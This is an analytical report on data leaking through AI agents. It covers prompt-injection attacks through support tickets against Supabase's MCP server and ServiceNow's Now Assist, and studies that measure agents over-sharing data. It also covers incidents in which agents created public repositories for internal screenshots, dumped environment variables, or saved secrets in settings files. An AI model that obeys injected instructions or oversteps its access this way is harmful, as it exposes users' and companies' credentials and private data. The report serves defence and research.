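| Make the connection read-only | Yes | No |
| Use a role that cannot open the token table | No | No |
| Read tickets in a session with no SQL tool | No | No |
| Check each write before it runs | Yes | Only if the check misses it |

A read-only connection is the easiest defense to set up. Supabase's server has a mode that runs all SQL as a database user who cannot write, and it switches off the server's other tools that change anything, so the third query would have failed. Willison points out that this removes one part of his lethal trifecta, the channel for sending data out, but he still sees enormous risk in a read-only connection. The second query would still have succeeded. The agent would then have the tokens in its context, and if it had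 a tool for making web requests, it could send them out that way. MCP Directory adds that the agent can leak them in its own reply. In this demonstration only the developer reads that reply, so the tokens would escape only if somebody passed it on, for instance by pasting a summary into the ticket.

A narrower role stops the attack one query earlier. If the role can open only the support tables, the query for the tokens returns an error, whatever is in the ticket. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, a post promoting Tansive's own software for controlling agents, replays the attack against policies of this kind and reports that they block it. Narrowing the role is the best single change for the demonstration as General Analysis built it, because listing tickets never requires the token table. But the same attacker could still ask for another customer's messages,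 which any role that lists tickets has to be able to read. Developers also connect Cursor to a database so that it can build and repair the whole application, and a role limited to two tables would make it useless for most of that work.

Keeping untrusted text away from the SQL tool is hard here because the tickets are in the database. The same MCP server supplies both the tickets and the tool, so a developer can't separate them by disconnecting a server. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter proposed splitting the work between two model contexts, one that reads tickets and another that can run SQL, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The code might pass along a ticket number and a category from a fixed list. As long as it never forwarded free text, an injected instruction couldn't reach the context that runs SQL. The commenter acknowledged that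 Cursor has only one context, and said this made it insane to connect Cursor to a production database.

The last option is to check the write. Most programs like Cursor ask the developer to approve each tool call, so the attack works only if the developer approves the queries or has turned approval off. A developer who asked for a list of tickets has a good chance of noticing a request to insert secret tokens, but by then they have already approved a query that reads the token table. Supabase expects people to tire of approving calls, and it warns them to check that no part of a call is hidden off screen. A program could also refuse to write restricted data where customers can read it, but it would have to track where the data came from.

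*Systematization of Knowledge* correctly notes that the attack was detectable, because no normal support workflow would open the token table. But an alert after the third query comes after the tokens have been published. A monitor could block the second query instead, but a narrower database role would block it too.

### What Supabase changed

Supabase had begun adding defences before the demonstration attracted wide attention. In July 2025 an engineer who worked on the server wrote in the Hacker News thread that the company had made three changes a few weeks earlier. It encouraged read-only mode in its documentation, wrapped every SQL result in text that discourages the model from obeying commands in the result, and wrote tests to confirm that weaker models resisted the attack. The engineer reported that the published attacks then stopped working, even on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model,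 but described the changes as mitigations for an unsolved problem. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

Tests like these show only that a model resists the texts they include, and an attacker can write a different one. Other commenters criticised a defence meant to "discourage" a computer from doing something, and one wondered how to tell a security team that the best available protection was a polite request. By September Supabase had accepted much of this criticism. In its reply, the company lists the wrapper, along with experiments in using models to detect dangerous content, among the things it got wrong, because these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it.

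In its reply, Supabase mainly recommended never connecting an agent to production data, the live data of an application's real users. For anyone running the whole system, including the model, it also suggested CaMeL, a research design that separates untrusted data from the part of the system that decides what to do. The advice about production data is sound because a test database has no real tokens to steal, unless someone fills it with a copy of the live one. But people may not follow it. Supabase admits in the same reply that many of its users build applications by instructing an AI, have no separate test environment, and develop directly on the production database.

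In 2026 the advice is much the same but more prominent. Supabase tells developers to use the server only for development and testing, to keep it away from their own customers, and to choose read-only mode if they must connect it to real data. It also recommends limiting the server to one project, leaving approval on and disabling groups of tools they don't need, and it warns that the wrapper around SQL results is "not foolproof". These protections still depend on how the developer sets up the connection. The project's GitHub page recommends read-only mode by default, but a parameter in the server's web address turns it on. The dashboard fills in this parameter, while the basic example on the GitHub page leaves it out. Limiting the server to one project takes another parameter, without which the server can reach every project in the organisation.

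Supabase has also added ways to limit the access a credential gives. In August 2026 it let large customers manage access to its MCP server through their own sign-in systems, with each employee limited to the projects and permissions they already had (Supabase, 2026). On 6 October it made scoped access tokens generally available, including for the MCP server. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) explains that anyone connecting an agent with a token previously had to give it the account's full access. The server now checks the token's permissions at every tool call, and SQL runs read-only unless the token grants write access to the database.

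If the developer in the demonstration had used a new token with default permissions, the third query would have failed. This is an improvement on a setting in a web address, because a model can't bypass it. The second query would probably still have worked. Firerun describes read and read-write permissions for a project's whole database but mentions none for individual tables. Revealing a project's secret API keys requires a separate permission, but Supabase treats an application's own table of tokens as ordinary data. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* adds that developers can still create tokens with full access, which the dashboard marks as "Legacy".

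Supabase made its most substantial change for row-level security later that month, in a different product. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes a server that a developer builds for an application's customers. Each call runs as the signed-in customer, with no service_role key, so the database applies its policies to everything the agent requests. The example tool returns two columns and at most twenty rows of unfinished tasks, far less than an agent with free use of SQL could request. A stranger's instructions could no longer make the agent read a table that the customer can't open, but they could still make it read the customer's own data. The results go into ChatGPT or Claude, where the customer may have connected other tools.

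### ServiceNow: a ticket that recruits a second agent

Access rules applied in full when Aaron Costello tested Now Assist for AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software. Now Assist is the set of AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle internal requests such as IT faults. According to AppOmni, Costello made two standard agents available to an administrator. One reads incident tickets and sorts them into categories. The other can read, create and update records, including tickets.

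Costello also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not open anyone else's. As this user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy another ticket's contents into this one before continuing or, if it couldn't, to find an agent that could. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, that agent couldn't update records, so the platform passed the work to the second. The second agent opened the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. *Systematization of Knowledge* reports that the published analysis of the Supabase case recommended filtering customers' text for injections before a powerful agent reads it. Costello's result is a reason not to rely on such a filter alone.

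Three default settings allowed the second agent to help. The models available for Now Assist supported agent discovery, which lets agents find one another. Agents that an administrator published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each was discoverable by the others. AppOmni says users often don't realise this has happened.

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* misleadingly summarises the finding as malicious agents with few privileges recruiting agents with more. Neither agent was malicious, and by default both ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the conversation, though the second had more powerful tools. No agent had to obtain a password, and none broke the rules on who could open which ticket, because an administrator is allowed to read them all. A narrower database role, the best fix for the Supabase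 demonstration, would not have helped, since the administrator's job requires access to everyone's tickets.

In other tests, Costello got agents to email record contents out of the company and to give the attacker's account the administrator role. With that role, the attacker would have access to everything through the ordinary login and would no longer need the agent.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to make this clearer. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quotes Costello's response that the finding is alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options. AppOmni argues that how a company configures its agents can matter more than the protections in their prompts.

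ServiceNow's answer is accurate, because each part of the platform followed its settings. It is little comfort to customers, because a bug would have been patched, but each customer has to find and change these settings itself. But Costello's remark makes the defaults sound somewhat worse than his own article does. AppOmni writes that these attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without supervision, and the setting that forces every tool to run that way is off by default. It is unknown how many customers let agents edit records unsupervised. In the same article, AppOmni introduces AgentGuard, a product that monitors for this kind of behaviour.

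Its other advice, which doesn't require the product, is to have a person approve any tool that changes records or sends email, and to put agents into separate teams so that one that reads tickets can't call one that edits them. Approval has the same weakness as it does in Cursor. Separate teams would have stopped this attack, but only because the work was split between two agents. The record-management agent could both read and update tickets, so the attack might also have worked if an administrator had asked that agent directly to summarise the attacker's ticket.

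Another commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested a rule that would cover both cases. Whenever an agent reads something a user wrote, it should keep only the permissions it shares with that user, unless a much simpler program has first cleaned the text. Under this rule, Cursor could not have opened the token table after reading the attacker's ticket, and Costello's agents could not have opened the confidential ticket. But the rule applies again with each new author. An agent that lists twenty customers' tickets would keep only the permissions that all twenty share, and would then be unable to read or answer most of those tickets. The commenter expected the rule to be very hard to get right.

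## Tools that return more than the task needs: the AgentRaft measurements

The Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations depended on a stranger filing a ticket, but an agent can also send out too much data when no stranger is involved and every tool works as intended. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. Their program of the same name tests agents for data over-exposure, their term for an agent passing on more sensitive data than the user meant to share or the task required.

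Web servers have had a version of this problem for years, often sending a phone app a complete database record when the screen shows only two fields. Some developers now use GraphQL, a query language in which the app lists the fields it needs. The extra data is more dangerous with an agent, because the model that receives it also writes the emails. Lin and colleagues give two causes. Tool makers design their tools to return broad records so that they are useful for many tasks, and models often fail to work out which items don't belong in a particular message, even when they can recognise each item as sensitive.

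### A payment date and a card number

In AgentRaft's main example, a user asks an agent to find the date and amount of the latest payment in a transaction file and email both to an auditor. The agent calls a tool that reads the file and returns the whole record, including the card number and its security code. It then emails the auditor the card number and security code along with the date and amount. The agent had permission to read the file and send email, so a credential broker would have approved both calls.

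The definition uses four sets. *R* is everything the agent retrieved from the source, here the transaction file. *S* is what it sent to the sink, here the email tool. *I* is what the user intended to send, and *N* is what the sink needs in order to carry out the request. The over-exposed data is then

*O* = (*S* − (*N* ∪ *I*)) ∩ *R*

In the example, *I* contains the date and the amount. *N* contains the auditor's address, because an email tool can't work without a recipient. *S* contains all three plus the card number and the security code. Removing *N* and *I* from *S* leaves the card number and the code, which are in *O* because they came from the file.

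The final step keeps only data that is also in *R*, which excludes anything the agent made up. If the model had invented a phone number and put it in the email, that would be an error but not over-exposure. *N* prevents false alarms about data the task needs but the user never mentioned, such as the card number a payment service needs when the user asks the agent to pay a bill by card.

### The fields that stay in the context

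The formula counts only data that the agent sends onward. Suppose a more careful model emails the auditor just the date and the amount. *O* is now empty, and AgentRaft would report no problem, but the card number and security code are still in the agent's context. The set that describes them is

*K* = *R* − (*S* ∪ *N* ∪ *I*)

which is everything the agent retrieved that it neither sent nor needed and that the user didn't ask for. *O* and *K* never overlap. Together they make up *R* − (*N* ∪ *I*), the whole surplus that the tool returned. The tool determines the size of the surplus, and the model's wording determines how much of it falls in *O*. A better model therefore moves fields from *O* to *K* without making the surplus any smaller, and a later message in the same session can move them back.

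In the refund case, the shop's agent retrieved twelve fields and, if it worked as intended, told the customer only the date. *O* is then empty, and *K* contains the other eleven fields, including a working payment key.

The split also depends on what counts as a sink. Lin and colleagues labelled the sinks by hand, and the request that carries the context to the model isn't among them. If an outside company runs the shop's model and the shop treats that company as a recipient, the agent sent it all twelve fields in its first request to the model after the query, and all eleven surplus fields belong in *O*.

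### Finding the chains

An agent's possible actions are hard to list in advance because the model chooses them as it goes. AgentRaft begins by building a graph of the functions an agent can call, with a link from one function to another if the output of the first could serve as input to the second. A quick check of data types removes the impossible pairs. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then reads the descriptions of the remaining pairs and removes those that make no sense. For example, a function that reads an email and one that reads a file both handle text, but nobody would feed an email's text into the file reader. When the researchers checked the graph, 301 links were right, 11 were wrong and 20 were missing.

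The program then lists every path from a source to a sink that never visits the same function twice. For each path, it writes requests meant to make the agent follow exactly that path. Each request names the fields the user wants to send, and AgentRaft marks the other fields in the test files as candidates for over-exposure. The agent followed the intended path for 2,845 of the 3,035 requests.

While the agent works, the program attaches a taint label to each retrieved field that the request did not name. At every later tool call, it compares the arguments with the labelled fields. It also looks for values derived from those fields, since an exact text match would miss anything the model may have reworded.

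A tainted field that reaches a sink is not necessarily over-exposed, because the sink may need it. Three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) each judge whether it does, and the majority decides. They receive the user's request, the message and the description of the sink, along with principles from European, Californian and Chinese privacy law. Their instructions include an example in which a user asks the agent to email the total cost of an order to a tax address, and the agent attaches the full invoice. The correct verdict is over-exposure, because the invoice lists every item.

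The graph saves a lot of testing. On one of the four agents in the study, 150 requests guided by the graph found 93 of 94 over-exposing chains, while 150 requests that a model wrote without it found at most 11. AgentRaft had flagged those 94 chains in its full run, so the comparison shows how quickly the method finds the chains it can detect, but gives little information about those it misses.

### What the 57% and the 65% refer to

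Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, a large directory of tools for agents, to see what people build agents for. They then built four agents for the four most common purposes, with 121 functions in all, drawn from toolsets such as GitHub, WhatsApp and Excel. All four ran on GPT-5.1. The paper's conclusion incorrectly refers to an evaluation of all 6,675 tools.

| Agent | Chains with over-exposure | Requests with over-exposure | Surplus fields among those sent |
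|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 94 of 154 (61.04%) | 321 of 770 (41.69%) | 539 of 841 (64.09%) |
| Software development | 145 of 233 (62.23%) | 449 of 1,160 (38.71%) | 655 of 993 (65.93%) |
| Social media | 56 of 89 (62.91%) | 196 of 445 (44.04%) | 224 of 354 (63.28%) |
| Data analysis | 52 of 132 (39.39%) | 192 of 660 (29.09%) | 385 of 568 (67.78%) |
| All four | 347 of 608 (57.07%) | 1,158 of 3,035 (38.15%) | 1,803 of 2,756 (65.42%) |

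AgentRaft found over-exposure in 57.07% of chains. It tried about five requests per chain, and a chain could count even if some of those requests leaked nothing. The middle column shows how often a single request leaked something, 38.15%, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

The paper's introduction gives 65.42% as the surplus share of all the fields that the agents transmitted, but a note under the results limits the figure to requests in which over-exposure occurred. The other 1,877 requests also sent data, none of it surplus. If they sent as many needed fields per request as the leaking ones did, the surplus share across all requests would be about 42%. This rough estimate is closer to what the introduction seems to describe.

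The paper describes sinks as functions that send data to third parties, but all seven sinks of the data-analysis agent write to files, spreadsheets, charts, dashboards or a database. An agent that copied a full record from one of the user's files into another would therefore count as exposing it. That is much less serious than emailing a card number to an auditor, although somebody might share the second file later.

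### Who decides what is necessary

To check the judges, the researchers reviewed 400 requests by hand, 100 for each agent. The committee had correctly flagged 618 surplus fields, wrongly flagged 16 needed ones and missed 11. This gives a precision of 97.48% (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 98.25% (the share of surplus fields that were flagged). The sample included only requests that involved over-exposure. A request in which the committee missed every surplus field would probably not have been sampled, so the recall figure is likely to be too high.

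The committee's advantage over single models also needs caution. On 100 requests to the office agent, the three models judging alone wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of the 94 needed fields, while the committee wrongly flagged 4. Those 112 wrong flags mean that two or more models must have wrongly flagged at least nine of the same fields, so a majority vote on their judgments would have made at least nine errors. The committee presumably judged in a separate run, or with information that the single models lacked. The hand-checked accuracy may still be right, but the comparison doesn't show that voting produced it.

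The committee's accuracy is measured only by its agreement with the researchers about what a task needs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from cases where necessity is ambiguous. Their requests also make necessity easier to judge than usual, because each one names the exact fields to send. A real user might write "send the auditor the latest payment", and the auditor might want the last four digits of the card to match the payment to a bank statement, so what belongs in *I* and *N* would be a matter of opinion.

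The researchers could not test commercial agents because they had no access to those agents' internal logs, but they describe two cases. A user of the email app Shortwave asked its agent to find a workspace ID in a setup email and send it to a collaborator, and the agent also sent the integration and bot access tokens from the same email. A user of an agent called Pokee wanted to give a course provider a Zoom account ID, and the provider also received the phone number and email address from the same spreadsheet record. These cases show that the failure occurs in real products, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The 38% comes from four constructed agents, invented files and one model from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

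### The same models in two other tests

Two other studies measured the same weakness with data from the user instead of a tool. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, wrote 20 everyday requests that mention something private, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and gave them to three production models. They counted how many of the resulting tool calls contained sensitive data the tool didn't need. When a user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models included the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". One model sent a social security number and an income to an accountant.

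*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks using working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. The agent received an instruction and a longer text, such as a chat or an email thread, that contained both the information it needed and private facts it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code change with a short comment. It approved the change, but its comment also mentioned that someone named Rachel would soon be away, which it had read in the chat. A model checked every action for facts the researchers had marked as irrelevant.

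Both studies repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to avoid unnecessary private data and gave examples. Three models appear in both studies.

| Model | ToolMinimize: calls with surplus data | Same, with privacy prompt | AgentDAM: tasks with a leak | Same, with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
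| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 11.8% | 6.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the worst score on one test and the best on the other, so neither set of numbers can be taken as the rate at which agents over-share. In the first test, the private fact was part of the request. Li and Xu counted a calendar entry titled "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman" as a leak because "Appointment" would have been enough, but many users would prefer the longer title in their own calendar. With only 20 requests, one more or one fewer call also shifts a rate by several points. In AgentDAM, the private facts had nothing to do with the task, which makes them easier to leave out. The agents also often failed the tasks. Claude completed 35% of them, and an agent that gives up halfway has had fewer chances to leak.

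Models leaked more often in tasks that required more writing. In Zharmagambetov and colleagues' test, at least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A privacy prompt reduced the Reddit count to 18 but did not reduce leaks in GitLab comments, where the count went from 10 of 20 to 11.

They also asked whether developers could skip such tests and simply ask a model if sharing a fact would be appropriate. They report that this overstates how well the models behave, but the comparison needs correcting because its behaviour scores are identical to the task-completion scores in the main results. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, asking overstated how well GPT-4o (91.5% against 63.8%) and GPT-4o mini (89.0% against 54.1%) behaved, was about right for GPT-4 Turbo, and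 understated both Llama models. Overstating two of the five models is still enough to make the shortcut unsafe.

### Rewriting the call before it leaves

Li and Xu built ToolMinimize, a filter that rewrites each call an agent makes to its tools. In their opening example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist, and the agent gives the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital in New York. Blocking the call would lose the forecast, so ToolMinimize replaces the location with "New York, NY", which is all the service needs.

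A call's privacy cost is the sum of the scores of its sensitive items. Items the tool needs score zero. Every other item scores from 1 to 4 for sensitivity, multiplied by a factor for how far the user can trust the tool's operator (0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement). The weather call scores 10, with 4 points for the hospital and 3 each for the street address and the postcode, and the rewritten call scores 0.

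On 307 calls by three models, the filter cut the total cost by between 81.2% and 92.0%, typically taking about two thousandths of a second per call. However, the total includes only items that the filter detects, so a phone number it misses adds nothing to the total before or after filtering. The basic filter detects 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Adding a component that recognises names raises this to 73.9%.

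The claimed 100% "task validity" means that each rewritten call still had every field the researchers considered necessary, in a form the tool accepts. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map lookups, and the filter had removed the address from them.

Free text is harder to filter. The basic filter works from a tool's list of required fields. An email needs a body, so the filter treats the whole body as necessary and would let the card number through to the auditor. Li and Xu found that all the emails and messages in one of their test sets scored zero for this reason. They added an optional step in which GPT-4o decides whether each sensitive item in the text serves the user's task. This adds about 0.8 seconds per call and raised the average reduction on their own scenarios from 71.1% to 90.9%. It again relies on a model to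 decide what is necessary, though that model has a narrower job than the agent.

ToolMinimize acts on what the agent sends, so it can shrink *O* but not *K*. Shrinking *K* requires removing the surplus before the agent reads it, by masking fields in the response or changing the tool. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried a version of this by having GPT-4o filter the user's text before the agent received it, and got poor results. It is difficult to decide in advance what a task will need. Lin and colleagues favour splitting broad tools into small ones that each return one kind of answer, such as a refund date.

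### Data minimisation in the GDPR

All three studies take their idea of "necessary" from data minimisation, a principle in privacy law. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing.

This rule is broader than the over-exposure formula because the GDPR's definition of processing includes retrieving, consulting and storing data as well as disclosing it. The rule therefore covers *K* as well as *O*. When the shop's agent loads a customer's date of birth to answer a question about a refund, the shop has processed the date of birth, even if the agent never repeats it.

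The formula and the GDPR also differ over whose purpose matters. In the formula, the user's intention justifies returning a field. Under the GDPR, the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, has to specify its purposes and be able to show that the data is necessary for them. The shop might say that its purpose is customer support in general, for which a support agent plausibly needs the phone number and the account status. It would have more difficulty justifying the date of birth, especially if the purpose were answering one question about one refund. The amount of surplus depends on how broadly the shop may define its purpose, which a vote of three models can't settle. Li and Xu say that their sensitivity scores approximate harm and do not determine compliance.

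In another way the rule is narrower, because it covers only personal data. The payment key in the staff note identifies nobody, so minimisation doesn't apply to it, although it is the most damaging field in the row.

Instructing an agent to minimise the data it uses is also weaker than limiting the data it can access. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of web agents that does involve an attacker, distinguishes what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach. When the approved source lacks a piece of information, an agent pursuing its goal may look in sources it isn't authorised to use, and a manipulated website can then get it to disclose what it has gathered. Instructions to use the least necessary data only partly reduced these disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The paper also describes an alternative, AirGapAgent, in which a separate model passes the agent only the data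 its current task requires.

### PixelLeak: the right pictures in a public place

Glow's *PixelLeak* is the original report on the coding agents that posted internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories. It covers more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations, in more than 900 repositories. In every case Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show reviewers that a visual change worked.

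At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a change to an internal billing screen. The screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. Because the agent ran on the employee's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation, the security team didn't notice, and the images were still online when Glow contacted the company. A financial services firm exposed its withdrawal screen, which showed the name of an institutional client. In about a third of the organisations, developers used gitshot, an open-source program that uploads pictures of a change for reviewers. Some agents at large companies had found the program on their own and adopted it.

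Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5, a 2026 model, so this failure isn't confined to the older models in the other tests. The researchers asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private copy of the game Minesweeper and show them the result. The agent noted in its reasoning that GitHub can't display images from a private repository in the description of a code change, because GitHub's image service fetches them without logging in. It concluded that the images had to be somewhere else, "so I created a new public repo". It was right that the images had to be visible to anonymous visitors, and it treated this as a technical requirement.

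By the formula, most of this is not over-exposure at all. The developer wanted the screenshots sent, and the agent sent them, so *S* and *I* are the same and *O* is empty. The formula asks which fields the agent sent and leaves out who received them. To catch PixelLeak, it would need a separate calculation for each recipient *r*:

*O*(*r*) = (*S*(*r*) − (*N*(*r*) ∪ *I*(*r*))) ∩ *R*

For the reviewers, *O* is still empty. For the general public, *I* and *N* are both empty, because the developer didn't intend the public to see anything and the review didn't require it, so every screenshot is in *O*. Data minimisation would cover the billing records if they concern individuals, but not a picture of an unreleased feature.

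Glow sells security software for employees' devices, and its numbers are hard to check. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that the company has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether any outsider downloaded them. Nobody knows how many agents faced the same obstacle and stopped to ask the developer, so the figure of 300 organisations can't be converted into a rate.

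Glow advises companies to start their search with people who commit code to private repositories, including former employees, because most of the images were in personal accounts. Automatic scanners are little help because they read text and the secrets are in images. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) quotes Glow's advice that, to prevent leaks, security teams rather than individual developers should control whether agents may work unattended. A developer who had to approve the creation of a public repository would have had a chance to object.

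GitHub had removed the original obstacle four weeks before Glow published. According to Mynavi News, version 2.99.0 of GitHub's command-line tool, released on 1 September, lets users and agents attach images to code changes, although Tom's Hardware described the feature as still missing. The feature requires write access to the repository and doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. Agents that had saved the old workaround as a skill will presumably keep using it until somebody deletes the skill.

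## Passwords and keys that arrive as ordinary data: coding agents and configuration files

Coding agents work in folders that often contain credentials. A program that needs a database password usually reads it from a configuration file or an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. An agent that can open files and run commands can read both, so it can receive a key in a tool's output even if nobody issued it one, as the shop's payment key arrived in a staff note.

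In November 2026 NordLayer, which sells security tools to companies, described a case that its monitoring product had caught. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing a GitLab access token. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service.

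Later the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It listed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords and tokens. It then wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them". This was good advice; rotating a credential means replacing it and revoking the old one.

The assistant needed one token, but the model didn't need to see it. The model could have written a command that loaded the file and referred to the token by name. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, would have filled in the value on the engineer's computer, and the model would have received only GitLab's response.

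The project's instructions carried over between sessions and sent the assistant to the same file each time, so correcting them would have done more than giving the assistant a better memory. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika instead blames the technology, because agents don't retain rules between sessions. The case involves one unnamed company, and the account comes from the vendor whose product found the leak. The vendor mentions no misuse of the credentials and doesn't indicate how common such leaks are.

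### A password can be changed, a medical record can't be recalled

A leaked secret can expose data that the agent never read. The assistant had not opened any personnel records, but somebody who found the human resources token in a log of its session might be able to open them. A new credential can also change what an agent can reach. In NordLayer's second case, an employee who could not get certain internal pages through the company's official MCP connection asked the assistant whether a new access token would work, and it did.

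Attackers can exploit a leaked secret within minutes. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article presenting the view of GitGuardian, which detects leaked credentials, describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026. An attacker's agent searched public GitHub, found one application's secret and signed in with it. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets.

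The owner of a leaked secret can revoke it, which disables every copy, including copies nobody has found. A hospital can't do the same for a patient's leaked diagnosis. Ayrey and Rice created TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two popular programs for finding secrets in code, but in *Secrets in Source Code Are Not A Code Security Problem* they argue that an exposed key should be rotated in the system that issued it, because editing the code does not disable the key.

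Rotating a password doesn't undo earlier access. One of the passwords described below belonged to the owner of a medical-records database. Changing it would keep out the next intruder but would not recover records already copied. An intruder may also have created accounts or keys that still work after the change, so the owner has to check the access logs. Changing a password can also break every application that depends on it, which may be one reason people put it off. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

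### How secrets get into tool results

| Route | How the secret gets there |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | A program needs it at start-up, and the agent opens the file |
| Command output | A command prints the environment variables |
| Error message | A service repeats part of a failed request, including the key |
| Log or trace | Monitoring software records requests and errors in full |
| Ticket or chat message | An employee pastes a key so that a colleague can use it |
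| Database column | An application stores its integration tokens beside its other data |
| Instructions or memory for an agent | A developer or an earlier session wrote it down |

Error messages are an easily overlooked way for a key to reach an agent. Sim, which makes software for building agent workflows, describes how an error's contents can spread through a system. An agent's request fails, and the service returns an error that repeats part of the request. The application sends the error to the model so that the model can choose the next step, and records the exchange in a trace. A later step may write the result to a file, which another run then reads. Even a broker can pass a key back to the agent this way if the service repeats the key in its error and the broker doesn't remove it.

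A secret hidden in one place can still be readable in another. Luke Marshall, writing for Truffle Security, describes a leak from a public software project in which a test script wrote all the environment variables to a file. GitLab replaces secret values in the logs of such tests, but not in files that the tests publish, and this file was published with a working token in it. No agent was involved, but one that opened the file would have received the token. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, a version of Anthropic's coding agent that runs in automated GitHub workflows. The agent removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could open a system file that listed the same variables. Anthropic has since blocked this.

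Developers also write keys down specifically for agents. Radware's *The New .env* examined the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential in these files, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation.

### From an approved command to a public repository

Once a secret is in the context, the model can copy it into a command. Claude Code asks the developer before it runs most shell commands, and answering "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule in settings.local.json in the project folder. Some rules are patterns that cover a family of commands, and others record one exact command, including any password in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example of each. One rule allows the project's tests to run, and the other contains a complete request to GitLab with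 an access token in its header.

If the model wrote the command, the secret was already in its context. Either a tool had returned it or the developer had typed it into the conversation, and the saved rule doesn't record which.

Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub for this file between 1 and 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). About one copy in 93 (1,122) contained at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* lists 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys, which bypass row-level security, so more than a third of the secrets opened a database directly. Another 43 were logins for public servers, some with the administrator's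 password.

Apiiro also searched older versions of the file, settings files that teams share deliberately, and saved transcripts of agent sessions, which raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) attributes 1,160 of these secrets to the wider search, though Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* presents them all as coming from the 104,185 files. menow.fr's *Claude Code* adds that Apiiro judged the credentials by their format and surroundings and did not try any of them. One organisation that Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key had been live.

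GitGuardian counted everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files since removed. It found 31,088 credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of those credentials worked when GitGuardian detected them. The large difference from Apiiro's total probably comes mostly from deleted files and repositories, though the two companies may also define a secret differently. Both sell tools for finding or preventing such leaks, but they searched public material, so other researchers could check their counts.

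To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to the developer's personal ignore list for Git, the version-control program, when it first creates the file in a project. That list stays on one computer, so it has no effect if somebody copies the project to another machine. It also has no effect if the folder becomes a repository later or if Git is already tracking the file. GitLab's guide says that Claude Code should instead have added a line to the project's own ignore list, which is copied along with the code.

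In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, Claude co-authored the commit, or saved set of changes, that altered the file. The agent therefore often took part in publishing the file, but it may not have chosen to include it, since the developer may have asked it to commit all changes. According to AI CERTs, GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits that Claude Code co-authored in 2025, against 1.5% of all commits it scanned, though the gap narrowed late in the year. Some of that gap may come from differences in the people and projects that use coding agents.

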